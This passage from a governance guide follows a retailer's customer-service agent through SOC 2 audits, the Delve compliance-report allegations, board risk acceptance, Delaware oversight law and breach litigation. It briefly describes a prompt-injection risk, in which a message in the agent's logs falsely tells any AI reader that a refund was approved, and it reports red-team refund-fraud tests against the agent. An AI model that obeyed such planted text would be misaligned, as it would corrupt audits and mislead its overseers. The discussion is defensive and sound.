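The retailer chooses another SOC 2 type 2 report because the corporate customer's contract requires SOC 2. The last report covered only the limits in the refund service. The next one will also cover the lookup tool, employees' approvals of larger refunds, and the tests that follow a change of model. The retailer also hires a separate security firm to attack the agent once a year.

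The next period runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. The restriction on the lookup tool starts on 15 January, so the auditor can test it only from that date. The retailer will send the customer the January test results in the meantime, since the customer won't see the report until late 2027. A short extra report will cover the last three months of 2027. The retailer will then move its reporting periods to calendar years so that the California auditor can reuse the same samples for 2028.

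The SOC 2 auditor will check that the payments team ran its 300-run test before each new model went live, but not whether the attacks were clever enough for the test to be useful. The outside firm's work addresses that question, and its report will include every attempt, successful or not.

No law or customer requires the retailer to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which would help more if the retailer ran a dozen AI systems instead of one. STAR for AI would add either another self-assessment or the same ISO certificate. AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the customer's question, but the joint offering with the AICPA is still a pilot. Tahirkheli advised companies to match certification to an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact. From January, the retailer's agent will be able to refund up to $200 and read one customer's orders. The expected loss from refund fraud is about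 $2,400 a year, so a certificate would be unlikely to pay for itself by preventing fraud. The retailer will reconsider AIUC-1 if a second large customer asks for it or the board raises the refund cap.

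## Checking that the evidence is genuine

The retailer could read its supplier's audit report carefully and still be misled if nobody had carried out the tests the report describes. In March 2026, former customers of the compliance company Delve accused it of supplying SOC 2 reports whose conclusions were written before any auditor had seen the evidence. Delve denies this.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, but it can't issue a SOC 2 report itself because it is not an accounting firm. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million. LiteLLM was a customer, and an attacker compromised its releases in the same month as the fraud accusations against Delve.

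### What the former customers alleged

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told a few hundred Delve customers that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. People at several of those companies compared notes and published their findings under a pseudonym. Sherry writes in *The Delve Scandal* that their article appeared on 18 March.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and searched them for stock phrases. One sentence about security software on laptops appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. A search for a few sentences can't establish that 493 reports were nearly identical, although later accounts often describe the result that way. That broader claim rests on the group's comparisons of whole documents. The group alleged that customers normally contributed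 only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a staff chart, and that everything else came from a template.

Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because many companies adopt the same standard controls and describe them in the same way. The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that all 259 leaked type 2 reports gave the same reasons for not testing the same four controls. According to these reports, no company had suffered a security incident, significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer.

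Suppose each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the three months that its report covered. The chance that all 259 did so would be:

0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017, or fewer than two in a million

Even if each company had a 99% chance, the figure would be only about 7%. It is much more likely that the sentence came with the template and that nobody had corrected it when the files leaked.

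The group also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the customer had not yet described its system. An honest auditor could start from standard wording and change it wherever the evidence disagreed, so the drafts alone don't show whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports and found that only a digital signature had changed. This makes real testing less likely, though a final report would also match its draft if every control had passed.

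Other allegations concern evidence from Delve's customers. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software let customers accept, with a click, ten default risks as a finished risk assessment and ready-made minutes of board meetings. Customers could also publish a "trust page", a public list of their security measures, before they had done any work. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver notes DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical controls.

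A ready-made risk assessment can do harm even if nobody intends to deceive. If the retailer had accepted a ready-made list of ten general risks, it might never have noticed that its agent's lookup tool could open 300,000 customer records. Ready-made minutes are worse, because a company that accepts them unchanged has a record of a decision its directors never made.

The accusers are anonymous and had fallen out with Delve. They also admit that one of their own companies adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and sent false answers to customers. These are good reasons to be cautious about their account of sales calls and private conversations. The results of their text searches depend much less on their honesty, because anyone can repeat the searches on the leaked files they published.

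### Delve's denial and the state of the case

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* described the overlap in wording as normal and the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers must review and correct. It stated that Delve provides "a draft report for customers to edit" and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. The two sides therefore agree that a draft came before the testing, but disagree about what the draft contained and whether the testing was real.

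Delve's chief executive later apologised to customers and acknowledged that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which security testers try to break in. Delve was also removing some audit firms from its network, stopping any automation that interacted with audit work, and making it clearer that its templates were only starting points.

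Kaushik also argued that the accuser was an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. That may be true, but stolen documents can still be accurate. The complaint about "cherry-picked screenshots" is fair for some of the article, but not for a search of every leaked report. Delve did not address the 259 matching test results in either of its statements.

The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Contractors for the AI training company Mercor filed at least five lawsuits over stolen data after Mercor said that the compromised LiteLLM software had affected it. One of the suits also seeks to hold LiteLLM and Delve liable, according to *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet,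 2026). The contractors may struggle to show that a better audit would have prevented the theft, since the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process.

The allegations were still unproven when Chio (2026) discussed them on 21 May in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. By early December, there appeared to be no reports of a court ruling, criminal charge or licensing decision against Delve, although the press often doesn't cover minor court filings.

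Delve's customers had to respond much sooner. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) told users on 20 March that the company's security controls existed independently of Delve, and that the only question was whether Delve had verified them properly. This distinction is correct, because a company with a worthless report may still have excellent security. But Scape based its confidence on its own review that day, so for the moment its users had only the company's word. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them.

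### Why fast, cheap reports sell

The company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the bill. It often needs the report to close a sale, so careful testing delays its revenue. DeepDelver described how one company was quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then $6,000 after it mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. The company signed anyway, and it says it received an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

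Many of the buyers who ask for these reports don't read them, so they don't reward careful work. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies ticked an internal box without opening the report. If buyers can't or won't tell a careful report from a careless one, the careful auditor has higher costs but doesn't gain customers. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars, where bad cars can push good ones off the market because buyers can't tell them apart.

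A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better incentives make auditors more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. When factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is also easier to remeasure a factory's emissions than to check which security controls were in place last year.

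Buyers can improve the incentives by checking evidence, without changing who pays. The accusers' company lost several deals when stricter customers questioned its claims. If a supplier approaches 20 customers a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of checking the evidence, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Even occasional checks therefore make buying a false report risky for the supplier.

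### The accounting profession's response

Accountants had noticed the problem before the accusations against Delve became public. On 1 February, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) described dozens of software vendors, some of which promised compliance within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms, so some refer their customers to networks of small firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm could be identical apart from the client's logo. The accountants in the article compete with these cheaper firms and gain if customers distrust them, but their claim is easy to test by comparing a few reports.

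In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explained how the AICPA's ethics code applies to auditors who have business arrangements with tool vendors. The guidance covers several contract terms that could make an auditor less independent or less thorough.

| Arrangement | Possible effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| The vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee | The fee may not pay for enough testing |
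| The vendor supplies most of the auditor's clients | The auditor can't afford to displease the vendor |
| The vendor fixes the deadline | The auditor may stop before the evidence is sufficient |
| The auditor must pay the vendor for access to evidence | The auditor may examine less of it |
| The contract forbids criticism of the vendor | The auditor may be unable to warn the client about a problem |

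The code allows business arrangements between auditors and vendors, but the auditor has to identify any threat to independence, reduce it to an acceptable level, and turn down the work if that isn't possible. Auditors are also responsible for what vendors promise on their behalf, so a vendor's guarantee of a "100% pass rate" could put the auditor in breach of the code.

The AICPA then turned to peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a selection of its work, normally every three years. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told reviewers in a May alert that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. They should ask whether the firm's timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see signs of elevated risk, they may compare about five engagements from different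 partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

Comparing five files is much better than reviewing one, because a reviewer with one file can't see that its text also appears in others. If half of a firm's reports came from the same template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them about 81% of the time. But a firm could vary its wording without testing anything, so reviewers also have to look at the evidence behind the text. With three years between reviews, a customer may also have relied on a worthless report long before a reviewer sees it.

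### Scores that companies give themselves

A company that assesses itself, with no outside auditor, may give itself a generous score. Many US defence contractors have to rate themselves against 110 security requirements from NIST and enter the score in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

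MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the government's database until June 2023, after it received a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Department of Justice's claims. A company that scores 104 has lost six points, so it has missed between two and six requirements. A score of −142 means it has lost 252 points and missed at least 51 requirements.

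A single case can't show how common inflated scores are, but they don't require deliberate fraud. A manager who knows that staff need a second proof of identity to log in may mark that requirement as met without knowing about an old server that accepts a password alone. The manager has little reason to look for such a server, because a lower score could lose the company a contract.

The retailer fills in a questionnaire of this kind for its card-payment contract. It now attaches a dated record to every "yes", and someone from the finance team picks ten answers and checks them without help from the person who wrote them. If the retailer only partly meets a requirement, it answers "no" and gives a date for finishing the work.

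### Evidence that AI agents collect or judge

Investors are still funding faster compliance. Comp AI, which uses AI agents for compliance work, raised $34 million in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*).

Automation improves evidence collection. The Journal of Accountancy noted in its February warning that clients used to send auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but software can now pull the data directly from their systems. A program can read the settings of every laptop every night and record failures as well as successes, whereas a screenshot shows one laptop on one day, and the person taking it can choose which laptop to show.

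The improvement depends on what the software reads. The accusers' company used Delve's AI to answer a customer's security questionnaire, and the AI answered about 70% of the questions. DeepDelver complained that many of the answers were false because the AI had relied on template policies. The AI answered, for example, that the company tested its backups regularly. Kaushik cited the same 70% as a sign that the AI worked, but that figure counts every question the AI answered, including any it got wrong.

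The retailer's policy requires the payments team to repeat its tests after every change of model, but in June the team was three weeks late. An AI agent that read only the policy would report that the team follows it. The agent would find the delay by comparing the test dates with the model's version history.

A vendor that helped to design the controls shouldn't also decide whether they work. Auditors have to choose what to examine, get it from the original systems where possible and draw the conclusion themselves. The Journal of Accountancy added in its April guidance that if the vendor counts as a "responsible party" for what is being examined, the auditor must be independent of the vendor as well as the client. A second AI product can't replace the auditor's independence, particularly if it runs on the same underlying model as the first and may make the same mistakes.

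An auditor who uses AI to judge evidence should measure how often the AI misses failures, for example by hiding 50 known failures among the records. If the AI finds all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate is 6% by the rule of three, but only for failures similar to the hidden ones.

Prompt injection can affect the audit too. The retailer's logs contain messages from people who tried to manipulate its agent, and one of these messages could include a false statement, aimed at any AI reading the logs, that the refund was properly approved. The auditor should therefore use ordinary code to compare amounts, dates and approvals. AI can help with questions that need interpretation, such as whether a complaint met the returns policy, as long as a person checks a sample of its decisions.

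### A checklist for the relying party

A relying party, such as the retailer reading a supplier's report, can't repeat the audit, but it can do a few checks in an afternoon.

| Check | How to do it | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and peer review | Look up the audit firm with the state accountancy board, and ask for its latest peer review report | Someone without a licence signs the report, or the firm has a record of poor work |
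| System description | Compare it with the product, and look for details that would be wrong for any other company | The text comes from a template |
| Exceptions and untested controls | Read every test result, and compare the reasons for not testing with known facts | Somebody wrote the results before the tests |
| One control | Choose a control without warning, and ask for the original record behind it | The policy or minutes describe something that never happened |
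| Self-assessed answers | Pick a few "yes" answers and ask for dated records | The company has inflated its score |
| AI-written answers | Ask whether the AI read the policies or the systems | The answers describe intentions |

The licence check should cover the firm as well as the person who signs. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, for instance, allows licensed accountants to provide attestation services only through a licensed firm. State boards may also publish disciplinary orders. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy warns that the names in its orders can resemble those of people who have done nothing wrong, so a match needs confirming. Even if a firm has a valid licence to do the work, the licence doesn't prove that the firm did it.

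A report without exceptions isn't suspicious by itself. If an honest auditor tests 80 controls and each has a 98% chance of passing, about one report in five will have no exceptions. But if a control wasn't tested, the report contains no evidence that it worked.

Tracing a control to its original record is the most useful check, because a template can't supply a record that the buyer chooses. It worked against the accusers' own company, which couldn't produce the penetration test its questionnaire answers described. The retailer should ask for something specific, such as the system log entry from when a particular employee lost access. It can view the record on a call if the supplier doesn't want to send a copy.

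The retailer tries the checklist on the contractor that maintains its chat program. The contractor has finally sent a list of nine logins and a SOC 2 type 2 report for July to September. The audit firm has a current licence and a good peer review. The system description fits the contractor's business, and the report contains no exceptions. But the auditor didn't test whether the contractor removes access when people leave, because nobody left during those three months.

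The head of engineering remembers a farewell email in August from one of the contractor's developers, and that developer's name is on the list of logins. The retailer asks for the record of her access being removed. The contractor can't find one, and her login still works.

This doesn't prove that the auditor invented the result. The auditor may have asked for a list of departing employees and received an honest one that left out the developer because she was a freelancer. The retailer has her login closed that afternoon and checks its own logs for any use of it since August. From then on it reviews the contractor's logins itself every month.

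## Assigning responsibility and reporting to the board

An individual employee has to review the list of logins every month, and until now nobody at the retailer had that job for the contractor's logins. The head of engineering received the developer's farewell email in August, but the contractor was responsible for closing the developer's login, and nobody at the retailer had been assigned to check that it did.

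The retailer now splits the job between three people. The head of engineering must make sure each developer's login is closed within a day of their departure. Only the head of customer service, who answers for the risk of a leak, can let the contractor keep a login open for a handover, for a week at most. Once a quarter, an accountant compares the logins with the contractor's invoices, which name everyone who worked. The accountant has never managed the contractor or agreed to an exception, so has no reason to overlook a login that should have been closed.

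Whoever is responsible for responding to an alarm also needs the authority to act on it. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm during OpenAI's evaluation in June, on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. At the retailer, whoever is on call can switch off the agent's tools without asking anyone, but only the head of customer service can switch them back on. A needless three-hour stop would leave the staff about 170 messages to answer, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of stopping a leak early.

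### Who may accept a risk

Companies accept many risks by default because nobody fixes the problem or decides to leave it. The retailer's board therefore sets limits on the risk each person may accept for the agent.

| Who decides | Wrongful refunds | Loss from one attack | Longest acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Up to $1,000 a month | Up to $10,000 | Three months |
| Chief executive | Up to $2,500 a month | Up to $50,000 | Six months |
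| Board | Up to $5,000 a month | Up to $250,000 | Six months |
| Nobody | More than $5,000 a month | More than $250,000 | The retailer must reduce the risk or switch the tool off |

The monthly limits apply to the total risk a person has accepted. Otherwise the head of customer service could accept six separate risks of $900 a month and exceed the board's limit without asking anyone. Each acceptance also expires, so somebody has to look at the risk again.

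Dollar limits count only what the retailer would lose or owe. They leave out the harm to customers whose addresses leak, who had no say in the decision. Each risk acceptance therefore lists the people who could be hurt. Nobody at the retailer may accept a known breach of the law, however little it would cost.

### The three-lines model in a company of 300

Large companies often assign responsibility for risk using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020 in *The Three Lines Model*. In the revised model, people in first-line roles provide the product or service and manage its risks. People in second-line roles, such as compliance and IT security specialists, advise and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management and reports its findings to both management and the board.

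At the retailer, the heads of customer service, payments and engineering have first-line roles. The fraud manager has a second-line role when planting bad refund requests to test the reviewers. If the fraud manager also set the refund rules, that would be management's work. The IIA describes second-line staff who make such decisions as being "in the kitchen making sausages", and someone else would have to check the fraud manager's work on the rules.

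The retailer has no internal auditor, and hiring one for the agent would be hard to justify. At $120,000 a year, the auditor would cost 50 times the expected loss from refund fraud and 30 times as much as restricting the lookup tool. A small firm that copies a bank's structure can end up with more people reviewing a control than running it, and each of them may be less careful because someone else will check later. Critics of the older version complained that it suited small organisations poorly and that its "lines" suggested separate departments working in sequence.

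The IIA treats the lines as roles that an organisation can combine or separate. One person can run a system and manage its risks, but nobody can be independent of their own decisions. The IIA has an interest here, since it represents internal auditors and aims to make them "indispensable to governance". It is still right about independence, which a small firm can arrange cheaply. The retailer uses the accountant for routine checks, and the SOC 2 auditor and the outside security firm for the rest. A company of five people may have nobody suitable, and should then tell its customers that it checks its own work.

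### Why each team thinks another holds the risk

The retailer's inventory included delivery notes, because a customer could hide instructions in one, and listed them as untested. Suppose the security manager asks who is responsible for this risk and finds that nobody is, though each team has a reasonable explanation. The engineers who built the agent regard the notes as order data, which another team looks after. The security manager's own staff check who can open the order database, but customers are allowed to write notes, so this check wouldn't flag one. The head of customer service assumed that the security team had approved everything before launch, and didn't know that the agent read the notes.

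Rallies' *IBM Study* reports that the IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, and 70% said internal teams deployed technology faster than IT could monitor it. These figures may overstate the problem, since the executives have some reason to blame other departments and IBM sells software for governing AI. But the complaint is plausible, because a sales or service department can often buy an agent and start using it without the technology department's help.

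Directors and executives also disagree about how much ownership matters. Fortune (2026) reported that in a survey by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer, 45% of board members ranked clear executive ownership and decision rights among their top three factors in AI readiness, but only 22% of executives did. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer explained that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved with it. Even if that is accurate, their shared involvement doesn't establish who is responsible for switching off an AI agent.

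Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) found that most organisations could name an owner, but few knew what would happen when a risk became an incident. A company can quickly test for this gap by asking the engineers, the security team and the business owner separately who would decide to stop the agent at 2 a.m. If their answers differ, nobody owns that decision, even if the organisation chart names someone. The retailer makes the head of customer service responsible for every risk from the agent, including the delivery notes, because that department chose to use it and can stop using it.

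### What directors owe under Delaware law

The retailer is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. These suits, called Caremark claims after a 1996 case, are very hard to win.

Most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for negligence, even gross negligence, so shareholders who sue them must show bad faith. They can argue that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or that the directors had one and consciously ignored the risks reported through it. Before trial, the shareholders usually also have to show with specific facts that at least half the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability. Otherwise the board keeps its right to decide whether the company should sue.

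The Delaware Court of Chancery applied these rules to a cyberattack in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, affecting up to 18,000 of its clients. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. One committee had received a briefing in February 2019, but a follow-up listed in the slides never took place. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

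Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the claim. He called the reporting between committee and board "subpar", but two working committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had discussed it. The shareholders didn't allege that anyone had told the directors about the password, so the directors could not have ignored it in bad faith. This reasoning seems to reward directors for not knowing things, although a board would lose that protection if it had no reporting at all and had made no good-faith effort to set it up.

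Boeing's directors faced such claims twice. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders accused the board of failing to monitor airplane safety. The parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to the company and extensive reforms, including a board committee on safety. In January 2024, a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. By then, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

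Zurn (2026) dismissed the second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August. The shareholders had filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts from routine board reports, presenting nearly all of them as warnings. The judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure problems reach the right people, and keep records made at the time. Such records can protect directors in court even when they don't keep passengers safe. The door plug came off despite the reports to Boeing's board, and the judge found that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes.

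Zurn also distinguished business risks, where judges defer to directors, from the law, which directors may not knowingly break. If the retailer's directors accept $5,000 a month in wrongful refunds, they are taking a business risk. They would face a much greater risk of liability if they learned that management planned to skip California's compulsory audit and did nothing. Courts sometimes allow claims about legal compliance to proceed. Bonadurer reported that in September 2025 a court largely refused to dismiss claims over drug-safety compliance at the pharmaceutical company Teligent.

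*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. The retailer's directors can reasonably expect a court to apply the same test, but the low risk of a lawsuit is a poor guide to how closely they should watch the agent. Glasscock himself thought the committees' conduct at SolarWinds looked "far from ideal" in hindsight.

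### NIS2 and New York's annual filing

European law gives senior managers more specific tasks. NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets cybersecurity rules for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Under Article 20, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, member states must ensure that an organisation's management body approves its cybersecurity measures and oversees how staff carry them out. Members of the management body must also take training and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

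The details depend on each country's law, since a directive sets out what governments must enact. Recital 133 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* describes a temporary ban that authorities could seek to stop a chief executive from exercising managerial functions. The retailer sells only its own goods and is probably outside NIS2, though an online marketplace of the same size would usually be covered. A covered company can show that it has met most of these duties with a dated approval, a record of the board's questions and a list of who attended the training. In Delaware, by contrast, directors have wide freedom to design their own oversight.

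Under New York's Part 500, a financial firm's top executive and security chief must personally sign its yearly certification or acknowledgment of noncompliance. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that before the 2023 amendment, a firm could not certify if it had found any lapse, however minor. Now an acknowledgment must list every section that the firm materially failed to meet, describe the extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they have been fixed. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* warns that anyone who signs a false certification could be personally liable.

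The security chief must also report to the board every year, including on plans to fix material inadequacies, and must report significant events promptly, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023). The signatures are useful mainly because cautious signatories will ask for the records first. They may add little in a small firm, where one person may hold both positions. That person signs in both spaces, according to Big I New York's guidance for insurance agencies, *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, so the second signature doesn't provide a second opinion.

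### One page for the board

The retailer isn't bound by Part 500, but its directors need the same kind of information to make decisions. The head of customer service's report for a meeting on 28 January 2027 might read:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | May the agent keep serving our largest corporate customer until 31 March, although one stolen login could expose 1,200 of its employees' addresses? The alternative is for staff to answer its 600 messages a month, at about $3,000 a month. |
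| Exposure | Up to $60,000 from one theft (1,200 people at $50 each). The chance before 31 March is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Basis: two engineers' judgement; no incident data. |
| Test results | Lookup tool: opened none of 200 forbidden orders. Refund fraud: 6 of 300 attempts worked, so the true rate is probably between 0.9% and 4.3%. At 20 attempts a month, that costs $36 to $172. Attackers who adapt their messages may do better. |
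| Overdue actions | Contractor to report all departures, including freelancers: 28 days late (head of engineering). Refund tests with the lookup tool switched off: 13 days late (head of payments). |
| Changes since 3 December | Lookup restriction in force since 15 January. New model in use since 18 January, after passing its tests. On 20 January an engineer found that the restriction treats all of the corporate customer's buyers as one person. |
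| Residual risk proposed for acceptance | The $60,000 exposure, until 31 March. By then, each buyer will see only their own orders. Owner: head of customer service. |

The exposure is above the chief executive's limit and below the board's, so the decision belongs to the board. The report puts the expected loss at between $60 and $1,200, and the cost of using staff instead of the agent for two months at about $6,000. The directors can see that the agent is cheaper and that the people at risk work for another employer.

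Suppose the board had instead received a page that read: "Known vulnerabilities: 214, down from 310. Critical: none. AI agent: green. Suppliers: green." Every item could be true, but the corporate account wouldn't appear, because the lookup tool works as designed and passed its 200 tests. The fall from 310 to 214 might mean that engineers repaired 96 flaws or that somebody scanned fewer computers. The page also contains no decision for the directors to make, so they can do little with it.

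Engineers need counts to plan repairs, and coloured lights help a director who has 20 minutes for the whole subject and can't read every test record. A light is acceptable if the page also states the figure that would turn it red, such as $5,000 a month in wrongful refunds, and who chose that figure. As Boeing's lawyers put it, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", so longer reports can make serious problems harder to notice.

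The head of customer service has an interest in making the agent look safe, so the security manager checks the figures and can add a comment that the head of customer service may not edit. The directors also meet the outside auditor once a year without managers present.

### What the minutes should record

Someone may examine minutes as evidence of a discussion years later. At SolarWinds, the committee's minutes named the managers who gave the briefing and recorded that a "discussion ensued". This helped show that the committee had done some oversight, but a reader can't tell what anyone asked. The company produced minutes of another committee's April 2020 discussion of cybersecurity only after the shareholders had filed their complaint. Glasscock found that these wouldn't have changed the result, but in a closer case a company might badly need a record that it failed to produce on time.

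Some lawyers prefer very short minutes, because shareholders can obtain them and quote them in a complaint, as they did with Boeing's board papers. There is sense in this, and nobody needs a transcript. But minutes that leave out the reasons for a decision can't later prove that the directors had any. The retailer's company secretary might write:

> The board discussed the report on the agent's access to the corporate account. Directors asked whether the agent could be switched off for that account alone, and the head of engineering confirmed that it could, within an hour. By four votes to one, the board accepted an exposure of up to $60,000 until 31 March 2027, because the chance of a theft before then appeared small. The chair of the audit committee voted against, because the customer's employees bear the risk and the customer did not know of it. The head of customer service will inform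 the customer by 2 February. The head of engineering will report the results of the new tests on 25 March. If the tests fail or are late, the agent will lose access to the account on 1 April without a further decision.

The dissent belongs in the minutes even though it lost the vote. Recording it proves that the directors considered the strongest objection, which here also led them to tell the customer. If a theft followed, the entry could embarrass the majority, so the minutes should also give the majority's reasons. The secretary writes the entry within a few days of the meeting, and the directors correct it at the next one. Delve's customers, by contrast, could accept ready-made minutes with a click.

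SolarWinds' missed follow-up is the easiest failure to avoid. The retailer's secretary puts each deadline from the minutes on the agenda for the first meeting after that date, and the item stays on the agenda until the minutes record what happened. If the engineers miss the 25 March deadline, the directors will still see the item in April, and the agent's access to the account will already have been switched off.

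## How the evidence holds up after a breach

Suppose a thief logs in with one buyer's stolen password on 9 March 2027, before the engineers have finished separating the corporate customer's buyers. The agent gives the thief the addresses of all 1,200 employees. The retailer's board had accepted this risk in January, and the customer's lawyers want to know whether that decision was reasonable.

Lawyers usually begin with a letter telling the company to keep its records. The retailer normally deletes the full text of chats after six months, so somebody has to stop that deletion the same day. If a US federal judge finds that a company destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were damaging to the company. Reports commissioned by lawyers may also have to be disclosed. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a judge ordered the bank to hand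 over a forensic report its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

The lawyers' questions then tend to come in this order.

| Question | What the lawyers ask for | What the retailer's file contains |
|---|---|---|
| What did the retailer promise? | Contracts, sales presentations, questionnaire answers, website claims, audit reports | A contract that requires "reasonable security", and the notice of the exposure that the customer received by 2 February |
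| What did it know? | Risk registers, test results, engineers' emails and chat messages | The engineer's finding of 20 January |
| Who decided? | Minutes, approvals, limits on who may accept which risks | The board's vote of 28 January |
| What did it do? | Change histories, repair tickets, logs | Work in progress on the restriction, due on 25 March |

This file mostly helps the retailer. Opposing lawyers can put the board's figures into Learned Hand's formula, but the result favours the board, because replacing the agent with staff would have cost at least five times the expected loss. They will instead attack the figures, because the probability was a guess, and quote the dissenting director.

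A similar file could have been decisive evidence against the retailer if it had ignored the order lookup tool in December. The retailer would have chosen not to buy a fix that, by the figures in its own risk register, was worth nearly four times its price. Without the register, the lawyers would have had to hire an expert to argue about those figures.

Writing less down can leave a company worse off after a breach. Its engineers will discuss faults by email whether or not anyone keeps a risk register, so without one the company may have the damaging emails but no record of a considered decision. A court also judges a company accused of negligence partly by what it ought to have known. Some managers still conclude that they should keep fewer records, because SolarWinds' directors benefited from not knowing about the weak password.

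It is safer to give every inventory entry an owner, a decision and a date. The retailer can defend accepting a risk if the entry gives a reason, but not if the entry is blank. Its weakest entry is the key to the model service, which the inventory listed as unreplaced since launch. If a thief uses that key before anybody replaces it, the inventory will show that the retailer had known about the problem for months, although replacing the key takes only an afternoon.

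### Weak security and false statements about it

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought both kinds of claim against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, in October 2022. Drizly had given an executive access to its code for a one-day event in 2018 and never removed it. The executive used a short password that was shared with other accounts. In 2020 an attacker used that password to get in, found the login for a database and stole information about 2.5 million customers. Drizly had been warned in 2018, when an employee published a company login by mistake and strangers used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency.

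The FTC alleged that Drizly's failure to take reasonable precautions was an unfair practice, and that its public claims to have appropriate protection were deceptive. Drizly settled, and the final order in January 2023 imposed no fine but required the company to destroy data it didn't need, run a security programme and submit to outside assessments. The order also required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run in future.

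The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, had more trouble with its case against SolarWinds and the company's chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, filed in October 2023. The SEC alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and false statements about them, according to a database of SEC cases at NYU. SolarWinds' website had said the company used strong passwords and limited access. According to the SEC, Brown had warned in a 2018 presentation that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state".

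In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let a narrow fraud claim proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC had argued that weak security broke a law on internal accounting controls. The judge held that this law concerns financial accounting, so the SEC couldn't use it to punish poor passwords. The fraud claim survived because investors could have relied on statements on SolarWinds' website.

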